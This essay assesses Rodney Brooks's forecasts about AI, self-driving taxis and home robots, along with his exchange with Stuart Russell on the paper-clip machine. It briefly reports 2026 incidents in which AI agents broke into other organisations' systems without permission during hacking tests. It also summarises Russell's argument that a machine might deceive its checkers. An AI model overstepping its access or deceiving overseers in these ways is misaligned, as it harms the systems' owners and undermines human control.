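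Physical work also takes time. A biologist studying how a drug affects mice over six months has to wait six months. A more intelligent biologist might save years by choosing a better drug, running many trials at once or finding an early sign of the result, but would still have to do some waiting. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Aaronson has trouble with a scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the surface of the Earth in hours or days. He feels that it must leave out "practical bottlenecks". One of his readers replied that every scenario of AI catastrophe comes down to AI being indistinguishable from magic.

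The reader goes too far, because bottlenecks make only the fastest scenarios implausible. A scenario that takes hours requires new technology to work almost at once, with hardly any time for experiments or construction. If it takes ten years, the machine can run the experiments and build the factories, perhaps with help from people who profit from the work. Bottlenecks give people longer to react to the slower scenarios, but they do not show that people would react or that they would win.

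### The paper-clip machine

Brooks's most specific claim about a future machine is that the paper-clip maker could never exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. He was answering an unnamed advocate of research on misaligned values, who had written that such a machine might invent incredible technologies, but that its decisions would still be "just plain dumb".

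Russell calls this the most explicit critique of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. As an example, Russell says that becoming a better driver will not make a self-driving car start refusing addresses divisible by seventeen. He traces the idea to David Hume, who argued that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. For instance, someone who studies a chess set cannot discover that the aim is checkmate, because people can play suicide chess with the same board and pieces.

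Russell answers Brooks by considering the situation Brooks describes, in which the best plan for achieving the machine's goals causes problems for people. He argues that whoever set the goals must have left out things people value. The machine carries out the plan and "may well be aware" of the problems, but Russell writes that it will not see them as problematic because "They are none of its concern."

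This wording keeps Brooks's literal claim that a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand what it was doing to people. Brooks also needs the premise that a machine which understands the harm will avoid it, but he neither states nor defends it. A con artist understands how victims will feel and uses that understanding to rob them. Brooks may have meant that a clever machine would realise that the people who asked for paper clips never wanted this many, but a machine can work out what people meant without having the goal of doing it.

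Russell overstates his case, however, when he calls the harmful behaviour "inevitable, given the way Brooks defines the issue". It is inevitable if the machine pursues a fixed goal by the best available plan and that plan harms people. Brooks also doubted that engineers would ever get as far as building such a machine. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* more carefully defines the thesis as the claim that at least one possible agent has the combination of goal and intelligence in question, not that every design could have it. That is enough to refute Brooks's claim that the machine could never exist, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build it.

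Another of Russell's examples fits Brooks's objection better. A household robot looking after hungry children finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value "but not its sentimental value". This robot does fail to understand the harm, and a more intelligent one would know how the family felt about its pet. Greater intelligence would prevent this kind of accident if the robot was already trying to please the family, but not if its only goal was to feed the children.

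Brooks and Russell agree more than their exchange suggests. Brooks himself gives a small example of a badly chosen goal, in which people who have just bought an airline ticket keep seeing advertisements for tickets to the same city. He blames poor design, not great intelligence. Russell concedes that it would seem stupid for a machine to change the colour of the sky as a side effect of some other task and ignore everyone's displeasure. He explains that this seems stupid because people usually care what others want and recognise that they do not fully know what that is. Russell wants engineers to build both traits into machines because he thinks machines will otherwise lack them, whereas Brooks expects something like them to come with intelligence.

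### Annoying machines first

Brooks gives a related warning about Hollywood scenarios. A story can make a machine seem magical by leaving out everything that would have come before it. He notes that in *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a woman. The robot in the *Terminator* films at least has a reason for lacking predecessors, since it comes from the future. Brooks argues that in reality, people would already have "lots of experience" with lesser machines, and the dangers would not arrive as suddenly as many expect.

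That experience already included false alarms in 2017. One of Brooks's readers wrote that Google had cancelled a project because its computers had started communicating in ways people could not understand. Brooks replied that the company was Facebook and that the press had sensationalised the story, which "had nothing to do with reality".

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking skills. Much of this fits Brooks's expectations. The agents were far from all-powerful, and the trouble came to light while people could still respond. Both companies paused some of their work and strengthened their controls, much as Brooks had predicted people would adjust new technologies along the way.

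Brooks had also predicted that people would not be taken by surprise, but the companies were. They had meant to confine the agents to the tests, and in one case the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The companies had years of experience with chatbots that invented facts, which was the kind of experience with misbehaving machines Brooks had in mind, but it had not prepared them for this.

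The agents also didn't fit Brooks's sequence of increasingly ill-tempered machines, in which people could tell from a machine's manner that worse was coming. No one has reported that these agents were hostile to anyone. They used forbidden means while doing a task they had been given, which is closer to the paper-clip example than to a machine that dislikes people. Such an agent can be polite and useful until it breaks in somewhere, so its manner may give people no warning.

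Russell gives a reason why warnings might become harder to see as a disaster approaches. A machine with a bad goal might do best by convincing people that the goal was reasonable until it had enough time to achieve it. This argument doesn't rely on magic, because it requires only a machine that can deceive the people checking it, and researchers can test for that. Brooks's prediction that there will be no surprise depends on researchers being able to catch the deception every time.

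Warnings also have to come early enough to leave time to prepare. Russell compares superintelligence to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could be sure how long it would take. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will hit, but people planning for dangerous AI don't know when it will arrive or how long their preparations will take, so they cannot tell from a run of minor incidents how much time they have left.

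## The dated predictions about AI research

A claim about future machines is easier to test when it has a date. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) put dates on 43 of his own predictions and promised to review them every 1 January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He complained that pundits could make wild predictions about AI because nobody held them responsible for being right or wrong.

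### Labels and colours

Brooks arranged the predictions in three tables, with 18 entries on cars, 14 on robotics and AI, and 11 on spaceflight. NET 2023 means something will happen no earlier than 2023, and BY 2020 means it will happen by 2020. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some entries give a window, with both a NET and a BY date.

Brooks based his dates on how much of a technology already existed. He gave a distant date if nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, and only a somewhat earlier one if there was a prototype. He expected faster progress where versions were already in wide use and engineers mostly had to improve them.

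He also expected arguments about definitions, with people claiming that things on his list had already happened. He had recently had a similar argument after tweeting that people first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's navigation used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for combining noisy measurements, and that this was machine learning. Brooks disagreed because a Kalman filter saves nothing for use on later problems.

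In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains how he scores his predictions. He leaves the original wording alone, adds comments beside it, and colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. A NET 2019 ("no earlier than 2019") prediction turns green once 2018 ends without the event. If the event still hasn't happened years later, he may change the green to light blue. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) counted five green predictions and no red ones. Three years later he had 14 green and one red.

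In January 2025, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened much earlier than he expected, but not in the way their promoters had promised (Brooks, 2025). His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which sometimes get help from remote human helpers.

By mid-2026, few of the dates were still in the future. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged seven more predictions before their dates arrived, none of them about AI research. He counts each date as a separate prediction, which left 19 open, including five marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He will drop the long tables from future reviews but still comment on each prediction when its date comes up.

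In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that after eight years his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. The disappointments he describes are mostly about robots, electric cars and spaceflight, so his verdict is little evidence of how well he predicted AI research.

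### The AI entries

Six of the 14 entries on robotics and AI are about robots. The table covers the other eight.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's score | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics start to murmur about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Right | It was already happening when he wrote |
| The technical press reports those limits | BY 2018 | Right | Little |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | The stories he cites called it oversold |
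| Venture capitalists see that "X + Deep Learning" is not enough for an investment to pay off | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Nobody measured it |
| People generally agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 | Language models are deep learning |
| The press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's three laws to measure progress | NET 2022 | Right | He gives no count of articles, and his final comments omit Asimov |
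| A conversational agent carries long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Demonstration NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | Assistants had memory features by 2025 |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open | He said he would need another post to explain it |

The first six entries are about what academics, journalists and investors would say or agree on, and only the last two are about what AI can do. Brooks was therefore able to do well on this table without foreseeing the technology. None of the entries is about a program that writes software or passes exams, and he admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models).

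In the same post, Brooks made a broader claim about ability but didn't date it. He wrote that a general intelligence would not suddenly appear and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". That description still fits robots fairly well, but it fits language models badly because a single one does many unrelated jobs.

The entry on academics was hardly a prediction, since Brooks published it on the first day of 2018 with a deadline of 2017. His prediction that the popular press would start saying that deep learning was finished was riskier. In January 2020 he had seen outsiders say this in opinion pieces, but not reporters. A year later he decided "we are there", because outlets such as *The Economist* had accepted that deep learning had been oversold. That is a weaker claim than the one he had predicted, since a technology can be oversold and still have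 its greatest successes ahead of it, as deep learning did.

His one red mark was for the entry on venture capitalists. In January 2021 he decided that many of them had seen through the hype sooner than he had predicted, and that he had let his frustration with them affect his judgment. But he had warned in 2018 that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly", and by 2025 he was complaining that hype still led venture capitalists to fund whatever promised impossibly large payoffs. If he was right about that, the red mark may have been a mistake.

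In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Asimov's laws are rules that fictional robots follow. In January 2022 Brooks expected that year to be the turning point for both, and asked whether he was "guilty of confirmation bias". A year later he observed that the excited coverage of ChatGPT had left out the Turing test, and he later called the prediction fulfilled after *Nature* published a story about the test's absence.

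Brooks is probably right about researchers, who mostly compare models on benchmarks, but less clearly right about the press. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges had picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, and many news outlets said that a machine had passed the Turing test.

### Language models as the "next big thing"

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month before Brooks's window for the "next big thing" opened. He argues that it was in the public mind that December but only became the big thing during 2023, and he concedes that he "was lucky on that date". He had also predicted that someone would already be working on the new idea and that papers about it already existed. This was correct, since Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*.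 The prediction was also fairly safe, because new techniques, including deep learning, usually take years to become famous.

Language models are hard to describe as "beyond deep learning", because a transformer is a deep neural network and engineers train it in the same basic way as the image-labelling networks of 2017. Brooks himself writes that language models are "built on top of these sorts of networks".

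He had applied a stricter standard in January 2022. He saw two or three candidates for the next big thing then, but concluded that there was "still no completely new" one because they all came out of deep learning. A year later he thought the field might be converging on "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older symbolic methods, and suggested that one might classify ChatGPT as an example. In January 2024 he settled on language models, which also came out of deep learning.

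Brooks's best defence is a comment he wrote under the original post. A reader named Yann had objected that the general idea of deep learning was "simply not going away". Brooks agreed, and said he meant that the hype would move to a "new poster child", which more applicants to the top graduate schools would then mention than deep learning. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022) quotes a later passage in which he again describes the next big thing as whatever replaces deep learning as the field's hot topic. If "beyond" refers to fashion, language models qualify, and Brooks gave it that meaning long before he could have known he would need it to defend his prediction.

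The prediction is also weaker on that reading, because a field that attracts so much attention was likely to find a new favourite by 2027. The bolder prediction was that no new favourite would emerge before 2023, and it came within weeks of failing. Brooks added that people would claim to have found one many times before then, and that none of these claims would "pan out". But enthusiasts had already made such claims for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and ChatGPT is a direct descendant of GPT-3. Brooks correctly predicted that attention would shift, but he was wrong if he meant that it would shift to a different kind of technology.

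Brooks did not recognise language models as the new poster child for AI when they appeared. In January 2023 he published some extra predictions without dates. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* quotes his prediction that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. A year later he called them the next big thing. He could consistently have believed both, since a technology can generate excitement without being very useful, but anyone who planned for a niche in 2023 would have been badly unprepared.

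### The agent that remembers

Brooks expected a conversational agent with long-term context to spread quickly once it worked, because people already had devices such as Amazon's Echo to run it on. The table lists its deployment date as 2025, without NET or BY, and he has treated that date as a deadline.

In January 2024 he considered the prediction half fulfilled. ChatGPT could listen and speak, and in his view it did not fall into recognisable patterns. But it had no memory it could update, apart from its "token buffer", the text of the current conversation. Two years later he wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought the agent might have arrived on time if language models had not been developed, though it would have been worse at language.

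By then several assistants could use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI began testing a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, and from April 2025 the assistant could draw on a user's past conversations in general. Google and Anthropic gave Gemini and Claude similar features during 2025. Typically the software adds saved notes or parts of old conversations to the prompt. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March can ask for a cake recipe in October and get one without nuts.

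That is long-term context in the ordinary sense, and it arrived in the year Brooks had named. In his comment of January 2026, he also wants some form of memory for particular events, probably continuous updating of the model, and an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". Today's assistants fall well short of this, because the software can miss the relevant conversation and nothing updates the model itself. But the 2018 entry did not require any of that, so Brooks seems to have marked himself too harshly. He did not revisit the score in mid-2026.

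The half that Brooks had passed, variety, looks weaker. Many people can now spot a chatbot's prose by its stock phrases. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues found that words such as "delves" had suddenly become so common in biomedical abstracts that language models must have helped with at least a tenth of those published in 2024. If such habits count as recognisable patterns, a 2025 assistant might pass on memory and fail on variety, the opposite of what Brooks found.

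An early candidate for the laboratory demonstration also appeared before Brooks's NET date of 2023. In July 2021 Facebook released BlenderBot 2.0, a research chatbot that stored summaries of what people told it and used them in later conversations. It probably doesn't refute him, because it was much worse at conversation than ChatGPT and the entry requires both abilities at once.

### What it takes to be wrong

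Of the 43 entries, 27 have only NET dates and six are NIML. These 33 predictions fail only if the event comes too early, so they count as successes if it never comes. In mid-2026 Brooks called his NET 2027 prediction about electric cars "solid" and, in the next sentence, "probably wildly optimistic". Both can be true because the prediction sets only the earliest date.

A "no earlier than" prediction is a real test when other people expect the event sooner. In 2017 car executives had publicly promised self-driving cars within a few years, and if they had been right, several of Brooks's dates would have proved too late. By his count, all 18 of the executives' forecasts that had come due by the start of 2026 had failed. His entries on AI research contradicted fewer forecasts. Probably no one in 2018 was predicting that journalists would give up the Turing test before 2022.

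Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident he was. Two people could both write "NET 2023" (no earlier than 2023) even if one saw a 5 percent chance of the event coming earlier and the other a 40 percent chance. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Brooks's predictions can't be scored this way without probabilities.

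| Stated chance of early arrival | Score if the event does not come early | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A confident forecaster gains more than a less confident one by being right and loses much more by being wrong, but Brooks's labels don't show this difference. If he had given probabilities, readers could also have checked whether the things he thought 90 percent likely happened about 90 percent of the time.

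Brooks scores his own predictions. His "hemming and hawing" category lets him avoid marking a prediction red when an event seems to have come too early. He has a reasonable case about Waymo, since "driverless" did not include cars with remote operators when he made the prediction. But he has no matching category for predictions that came true only in a weaker sense, such as the one about the press and deep learning. He does sometimes rule against himself. In mid-2026, he agreed to count taxi services with remote operators in his prediction about fifty cities, which made it easier to refute.

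Readers can find these problems because Brooks published a dated record and kept it. He left even the typing errors in the original post, and in the scorecards his old wording stands beside the new comments. But the original post gives 2022 as the earliest year for a first driverless taxi service, and later scorecards give 2021. The change did not affect the score, because in January 2022 he judged that no such service existed yet.

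### Other people's assessments

Two outside articles praise Brooks's honesty and realism without rescoring his predictions. *Worth Reading* (2021), a post on a computer networking blog, called him the only predictor its author knew of who was not afraid to compare his forecasts with what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented his sixth scorecard as a corrective to technology promoters' promises.

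Readers on the forum Hacker News were more critical. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion of that year's review, one commenter found Brooks "too self-congratulatory" about Waymo and thought his standard for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another said that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put their predictions on an outside platform such as Metaculus. Someone other than Brooks would then judge his predictions, but he would first have to specify what evidence would show that a "next big thing" was "generally agreed".

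Brooks compares his caution with a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Brooks reports that radiologists are needed more than ever and use deep learning as a tool. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, which is the kind of defence that putting a date on a prediction is supposed to rule out.

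Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions offer a fairer comparison than a single failure chosen by an opponent. Kokotajlo expects much faster progress than Brooks does. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. It described huge models that handled both text and images, chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. He also made mistakes, and not always by expecting too much progress. He thought AI would play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero came close to that level in 2022.

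Readers could learn far more about language models from Kokotajlo's account than from Brooks's table. But Kokotajlo wrote three and a half years later, after GPT-3 had shown what such models could do. Brooks had much less evidence in 2018, though he could have allowed more for surprises.

### The prediction for 2036

In spring 2025, Brooks published *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which covers the period up to 1 January 2036. One of the five is about language models, which he no longer suggests will be confined to a niche. He expects models that can explain "which data led to what outputs" to be key to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects companies to surround the models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in" and to compete hardest over those mechanisms, most of which nobody had yet invented.

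In his first review, in January 2026, Brooks found early signs of both. Google's Gemini had begun to give real citations with links, and a company was advertising on San Francisco buses that it could "guardrail your AI". He also thought specialised coding assistants had made real progress and no longer caused the kind of trouble he once had with ChatGPT.

The links are weaker evidence than he suggests. A link usually leads to a page that the assistant found while preparing its answer, so a user can check the answer against that page. The link does not show which parts of the training data led to the answer. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a model's training text for word-for-word matches with its output. But a match shows only where the model could have picked up a phrase, and the passage may have had little influence on the answer.

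His expectation about controls has better support, since the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests meant to confine them. But Brooks also claims that more training does not necessarily make models better, whereas "Boxing things in does." Coding assistants are a poor example of this, because developers also improved them by training models on programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Separating the two causes would require comparing the same model with and without its outside controls, and then an older and a newer model under the same controls. Brooks will have been wrong if companies in 2035 routinely sell models with few such controls because training has made them reliable enough.

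## Speed of deployment

Most of Brooks's predictions about cars and robots rest on the last of the seven errors he describes. He argues that people expect machines to spread as fast as software. When a company updates its website, every visitor gets the new version at once, and an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. An extra robot costs nearly as much as the one before it, and its buyer will want to use it for years. Inverse quotes Brooks as saying that he regularly sees decades-old equipment in factories, including PCs running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* repeats his conclusion that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people imagine. Old hardware can also slow the spread of new software. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits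 make when they predict the future* (2017) mentions that many old browsers are still in use because old computers cannot run anything newer.

Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and have about 290 million on the road. If every new vehicle sold from tomorrow could drive itself, replacing the rest would take about 18 years. But a taxi company can put new cars on the street without waiting for anyone to scrap an old one, and a carmaker can send new software overnight to cars that already have the right sensors. Tesla sold software to car owners on the promise that their cars would one day earn money as taxis. Brooks admits that he fell for this hype, and in one of his 2018 predictions he assumed that taxis would double as ordinary cars. In 2024 Tesla announced that its taxi service would use specially built vehicles.

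### Four time scales

In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames many bad forecasts on people who mistake the speed of one stage for the speed of another.

| Stage | Brooks's figure | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks took about sixty years to lead to language models |
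| Hype | No figure, but very fast | Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991 and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of continuous deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Brooks adds that once something works in the laboratory, major improvements often follow every six months or so. Someone who watches only that stage will expect factories and offices to change just as fast.

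The distinction is useful, but the figures are rough. Microsoft sold the main competitor to Linux, so it had more reason than most companies to adopt Linux late. Google was running its search engine on Linux in the 1990s. Windows came out in 1985 and was on most personal computers within about ten years. Brooks does not say how to recognise a reshaped economy, so the figure of 50 years is hard to check.

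Brooks also mixes research with deployment. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example from his own work. A moving robot gradually loses track of where it is. In 1985 he proposed that when the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it should work out how far its position estimate has drifted and correct the positions it recorded on the way. Two researchers in Toulouse presented the same idea at the same conference. Hundreds of people then spent decades making it practical, and his company's warehouse robots now depend on it. But most of that time went into improving the mathematics and waiting for cheap chips, which the newer essay would count as research.

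Brooks's account of self-driving cars starts in 1987, when he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He defines deployment as starting later, with a "really solidly engineered product". Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its deployment has lasted about six years, which is too short to confirm or refute a figure of more than twenty years.

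One reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps down to ten years. Brooks answered that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and wanted to be among the chosen. That is a guess about the reader's motives. Whether the cycles are getting shorter is a factual question that people can answer by comparing how fast older and newer technologies spread.

### Taxis in fourteen cities

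In 2018 Brooks gave the earliest year for each of several kinds of driverless taxi service.

| Service | Earliest year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A first service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 (2022 in the original post) | Waymo offers more than this, with remote helpers |
| Ten major cities, with cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo has the cities, but its cars do not double as private ones |
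| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 14 cities |
| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a restricted area | 2032 | Waymo appears to offer it |
| Every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Still open |

At the start of 2026 Waymo served five cities, and Brooks thought it had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo reached 14 cities on 2 September, when it began serving the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Amazon's Zoox is far behind. In mid-2026 Brooks described its San Francisco service as much smaller than Waymo's and "still not really available to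 the public".

Brooks was premature in marking his 50-city prediction correct on the ground that Waymo could not go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo added nine cities in the first eight months of 2026, bringing its total to 14, so the jump is smaller than he assumed. If it keeps adding cities at that rate, it will reach fifty in about May 2029, and Brooks will be right. He will be wrong if the total keeps growing by the same percentage, which would bring it to fifty in about July 2027. Growth at a steady number of cities per year seems more likely, because each new city needs depots, staff and permits.

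Rides are growing fast as well. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from Waymo's filings with California's regulator that the company gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Brooks was surprised that SpaceX's total number of Falcon 9 rocket launches had grown by 38 percent a year for eight years, which he called a very high rate for any complex technology. Waymo has not yet kept up its pace for that long. After safety incidents, it took its cars off freeways in May for more than two months, and its growth faltered over the summer.

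Brooks's remaining point is that self-driving cars are far from mass adoption. Waymo had around 3,000 cars in February 2026, about one for every 100,000 vehicles on American roads.

### The people who help the cars

Brooks objects to calling these taxis driverless mainly because people help them. He says Waymo has customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

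The dispute is about Waymo's remote staff. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) says they do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a specific question, and its software can use or reject the answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports the one exception the company described to Congress. Some American staff can make a stopped car move forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the arrangement to air traffic control. Since 2021, the engineering standard that defines levels of automation has distinguished advising a car remotely from driving it.

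In January 2026 Brooks wrote that cars were believed to need this help "every few miles". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies it asked refused to reveal how often people step in. But Waymo's figures make Brooks's number doubtful. In February it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet driving over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles driven per helper each hour. If every car needed help every three miles, each helper would answer a question about every 30 seconds.

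In California, too, Waymo's reported rate of remote assistance is far below Brooks's estimate. The company reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, during 33.3 million miles of driving, which is one every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. The count may leave out questions that helpers answer while a car keeps moving, so the true interval could be shorter, but it would have to be about fifty times shorter to match Brooks's estimate.

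Brooks also thinks that human help reduces the economic advantage of having no driver. Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars is one for every 43, which is cheap compared with a driver in each car. But that count leaves out the cleaners, mechanics and gig workers. Driving without passengers may be a bigger problem. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of their miles in California that quarter, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before.

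Even if Waymo's cars rarely need remote help, that help can matter a great deal. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave it wrong information, although the company had said its software could reject bad advice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that the helpers fell behind and stationary cars blocked intersections. The average of one request every 206 miles does not reflect such surges. The failure supports Brooks's argument about scale, since a precaution that had worked in smaller power cuts broke down with a larger fleet. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries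 to Washington*, by DiFeliciantonio (2026), reports that such failures, along with traffic jams on 4 July, led to public scrutiny of the cars.

### The taxi that was not due until 2032

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. It had come eight years before that date. He did not concede that his prediction was wrong, on the grounds that people help the cars and that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops.

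The first reason conflicts with how he scores the 50-city prediction, where he accepts Waymo's cars despite their remote helpers because "the world has changed out from under me". If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, it would probably fail. He made the seemingly generous concession on the fifty cities while still expecting to be right about them.

His second reason is better, because the prediction does require "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off. Brooks took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car rarely stops right at his house, which is on a very steep hill. In August 2026 a Waymo left him somewhere else even after he had spent over 20 minutes on a call with customer support. An Uber driver would probably have done better. But human drivers can't stop anywhere they like either, and one customer's trips don't show how far from their destinations Waymo usually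 leaves people.

Brooks has apparently already closed his 2032 taxi prediction. In mid-2026 he counted six open car predictions with dates between 2031 and 2045, but his table contains seven if this one is included. He presumably marked it "hemming and hawing", since Waymo is his main example of that. Someone planning a city's streets in 2018 would have cared less about the helpers than about whether people could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, and for that purpose his date was badly wrong.

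### Robots in ordinary houses

Brooks's predictions about robots have fared better. They mostly concern things that children can do. A four-year-old can explore an unfamiliar house, climb its stairs and open a door with a kind of handle they have never seen, and a nine-year-old could deliver most light parcels.

| Robot | Laboratory demonstration | In use | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
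| Gets around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | NET 2026 | NET 2030 if expensive, NET 2035 if affordable | No demonstration |
| Has dexterous hands | No date | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Suction grippers are much better, jointed hands are not |
| Carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | NET 2025 | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No date | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

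Only the entry on hands has a BY date, so for the others the question is whether anything has come early.

Several companies have shown more than Brooks acknowledges. In 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested two-armed wheeled robots in homes that were not in their training data. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms, though not always on the first attempt. Later that year the company reported that a newer model had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Brooks says the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are movie sets with wide, clear walkways. Physical Intelligence used real homes, but its robots could not climb steps, so they don't meet his description.

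In January 2026, days after Brooks wrote that no suitable home robot could deal with "even a single step", the manufacturer Roborock showed a prototype vacuum cleaner on wheeled legs that climbed stairs. A staircase at a trade fair is much easier than a cluttered house, but the prototype did demonstrate the ability he said was missing. Small four-legged robots also climb stairs. Brooks excludes them because they are unsafe near children and cannot do anything useful once they arrive, although his 2018 prediction required only that a robot could get around.

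In 2025 the Swiss company Rivr tested a robot in Austin that carried parcels from a van to the doorstep. Brooks's entry on deliveries requires the robot to put the parcel inside the front door, so the trial met only part of it. The evidence on elderly care all supports him. In 2025 researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed a robot that could roll a person onto their side in bed, and they did not expect nursing homes to use it before about 2030. Brooks points out that makers of humanoid robots are turning to lighter designs, which do less harm if they fall on someone but are too weak to hold a person up.

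He is especially doubtful about robot hands. According to a profile in the Deccan Herald, he does not expect robots to learn dexterity from videos, because people have no good way to record what fingers feel, as they do for images and speech. Other researchers propose adding touch sensors or having robots learn from others that people operate remotely. Pras Velagapudi of the robot maker Agility Robotics argues instead that a general-purpose robot can be worth having without human-level dexterity. The laundry results support him, since those robots had simple two-fingered grippers. Brooks may therefore be right about dexterity and still underestimate how much robots will do without it.

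None of this makes the boldest forecasts believable. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoid robots in 10 percent of American households by 2030, which is about 13 million homes. Starting from 10,000 robots in 2026, the number would have to grow sixfold every year. At 38 percent a year, the Falcon 9's growth rate, reaching 13 million would take about 22 years. iRobot took more than two decades to put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and a Roomba is far cheaper and simpler than a machine with arms and legs. The company 1X offers its home robot for $20,000, and its staff will operate it remotely for some tasks.

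### Software and the twenty-year claim

Brooks's figure for software has the most evidence against it. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, less than four years after its release. People already had the phones and browsers they needed to use it, and Brooks had predicted in 2018 that a good conversational agent would spread quickly for that reason. He defines deployment at scale as the path from a solid product to "mass adoption", and by that definition ChatGPT took far less than 20 years. He could object that a program that invents facts is not a solid product, but his sequence of stages does not allow for a billion people adopting a program before it becomes one.

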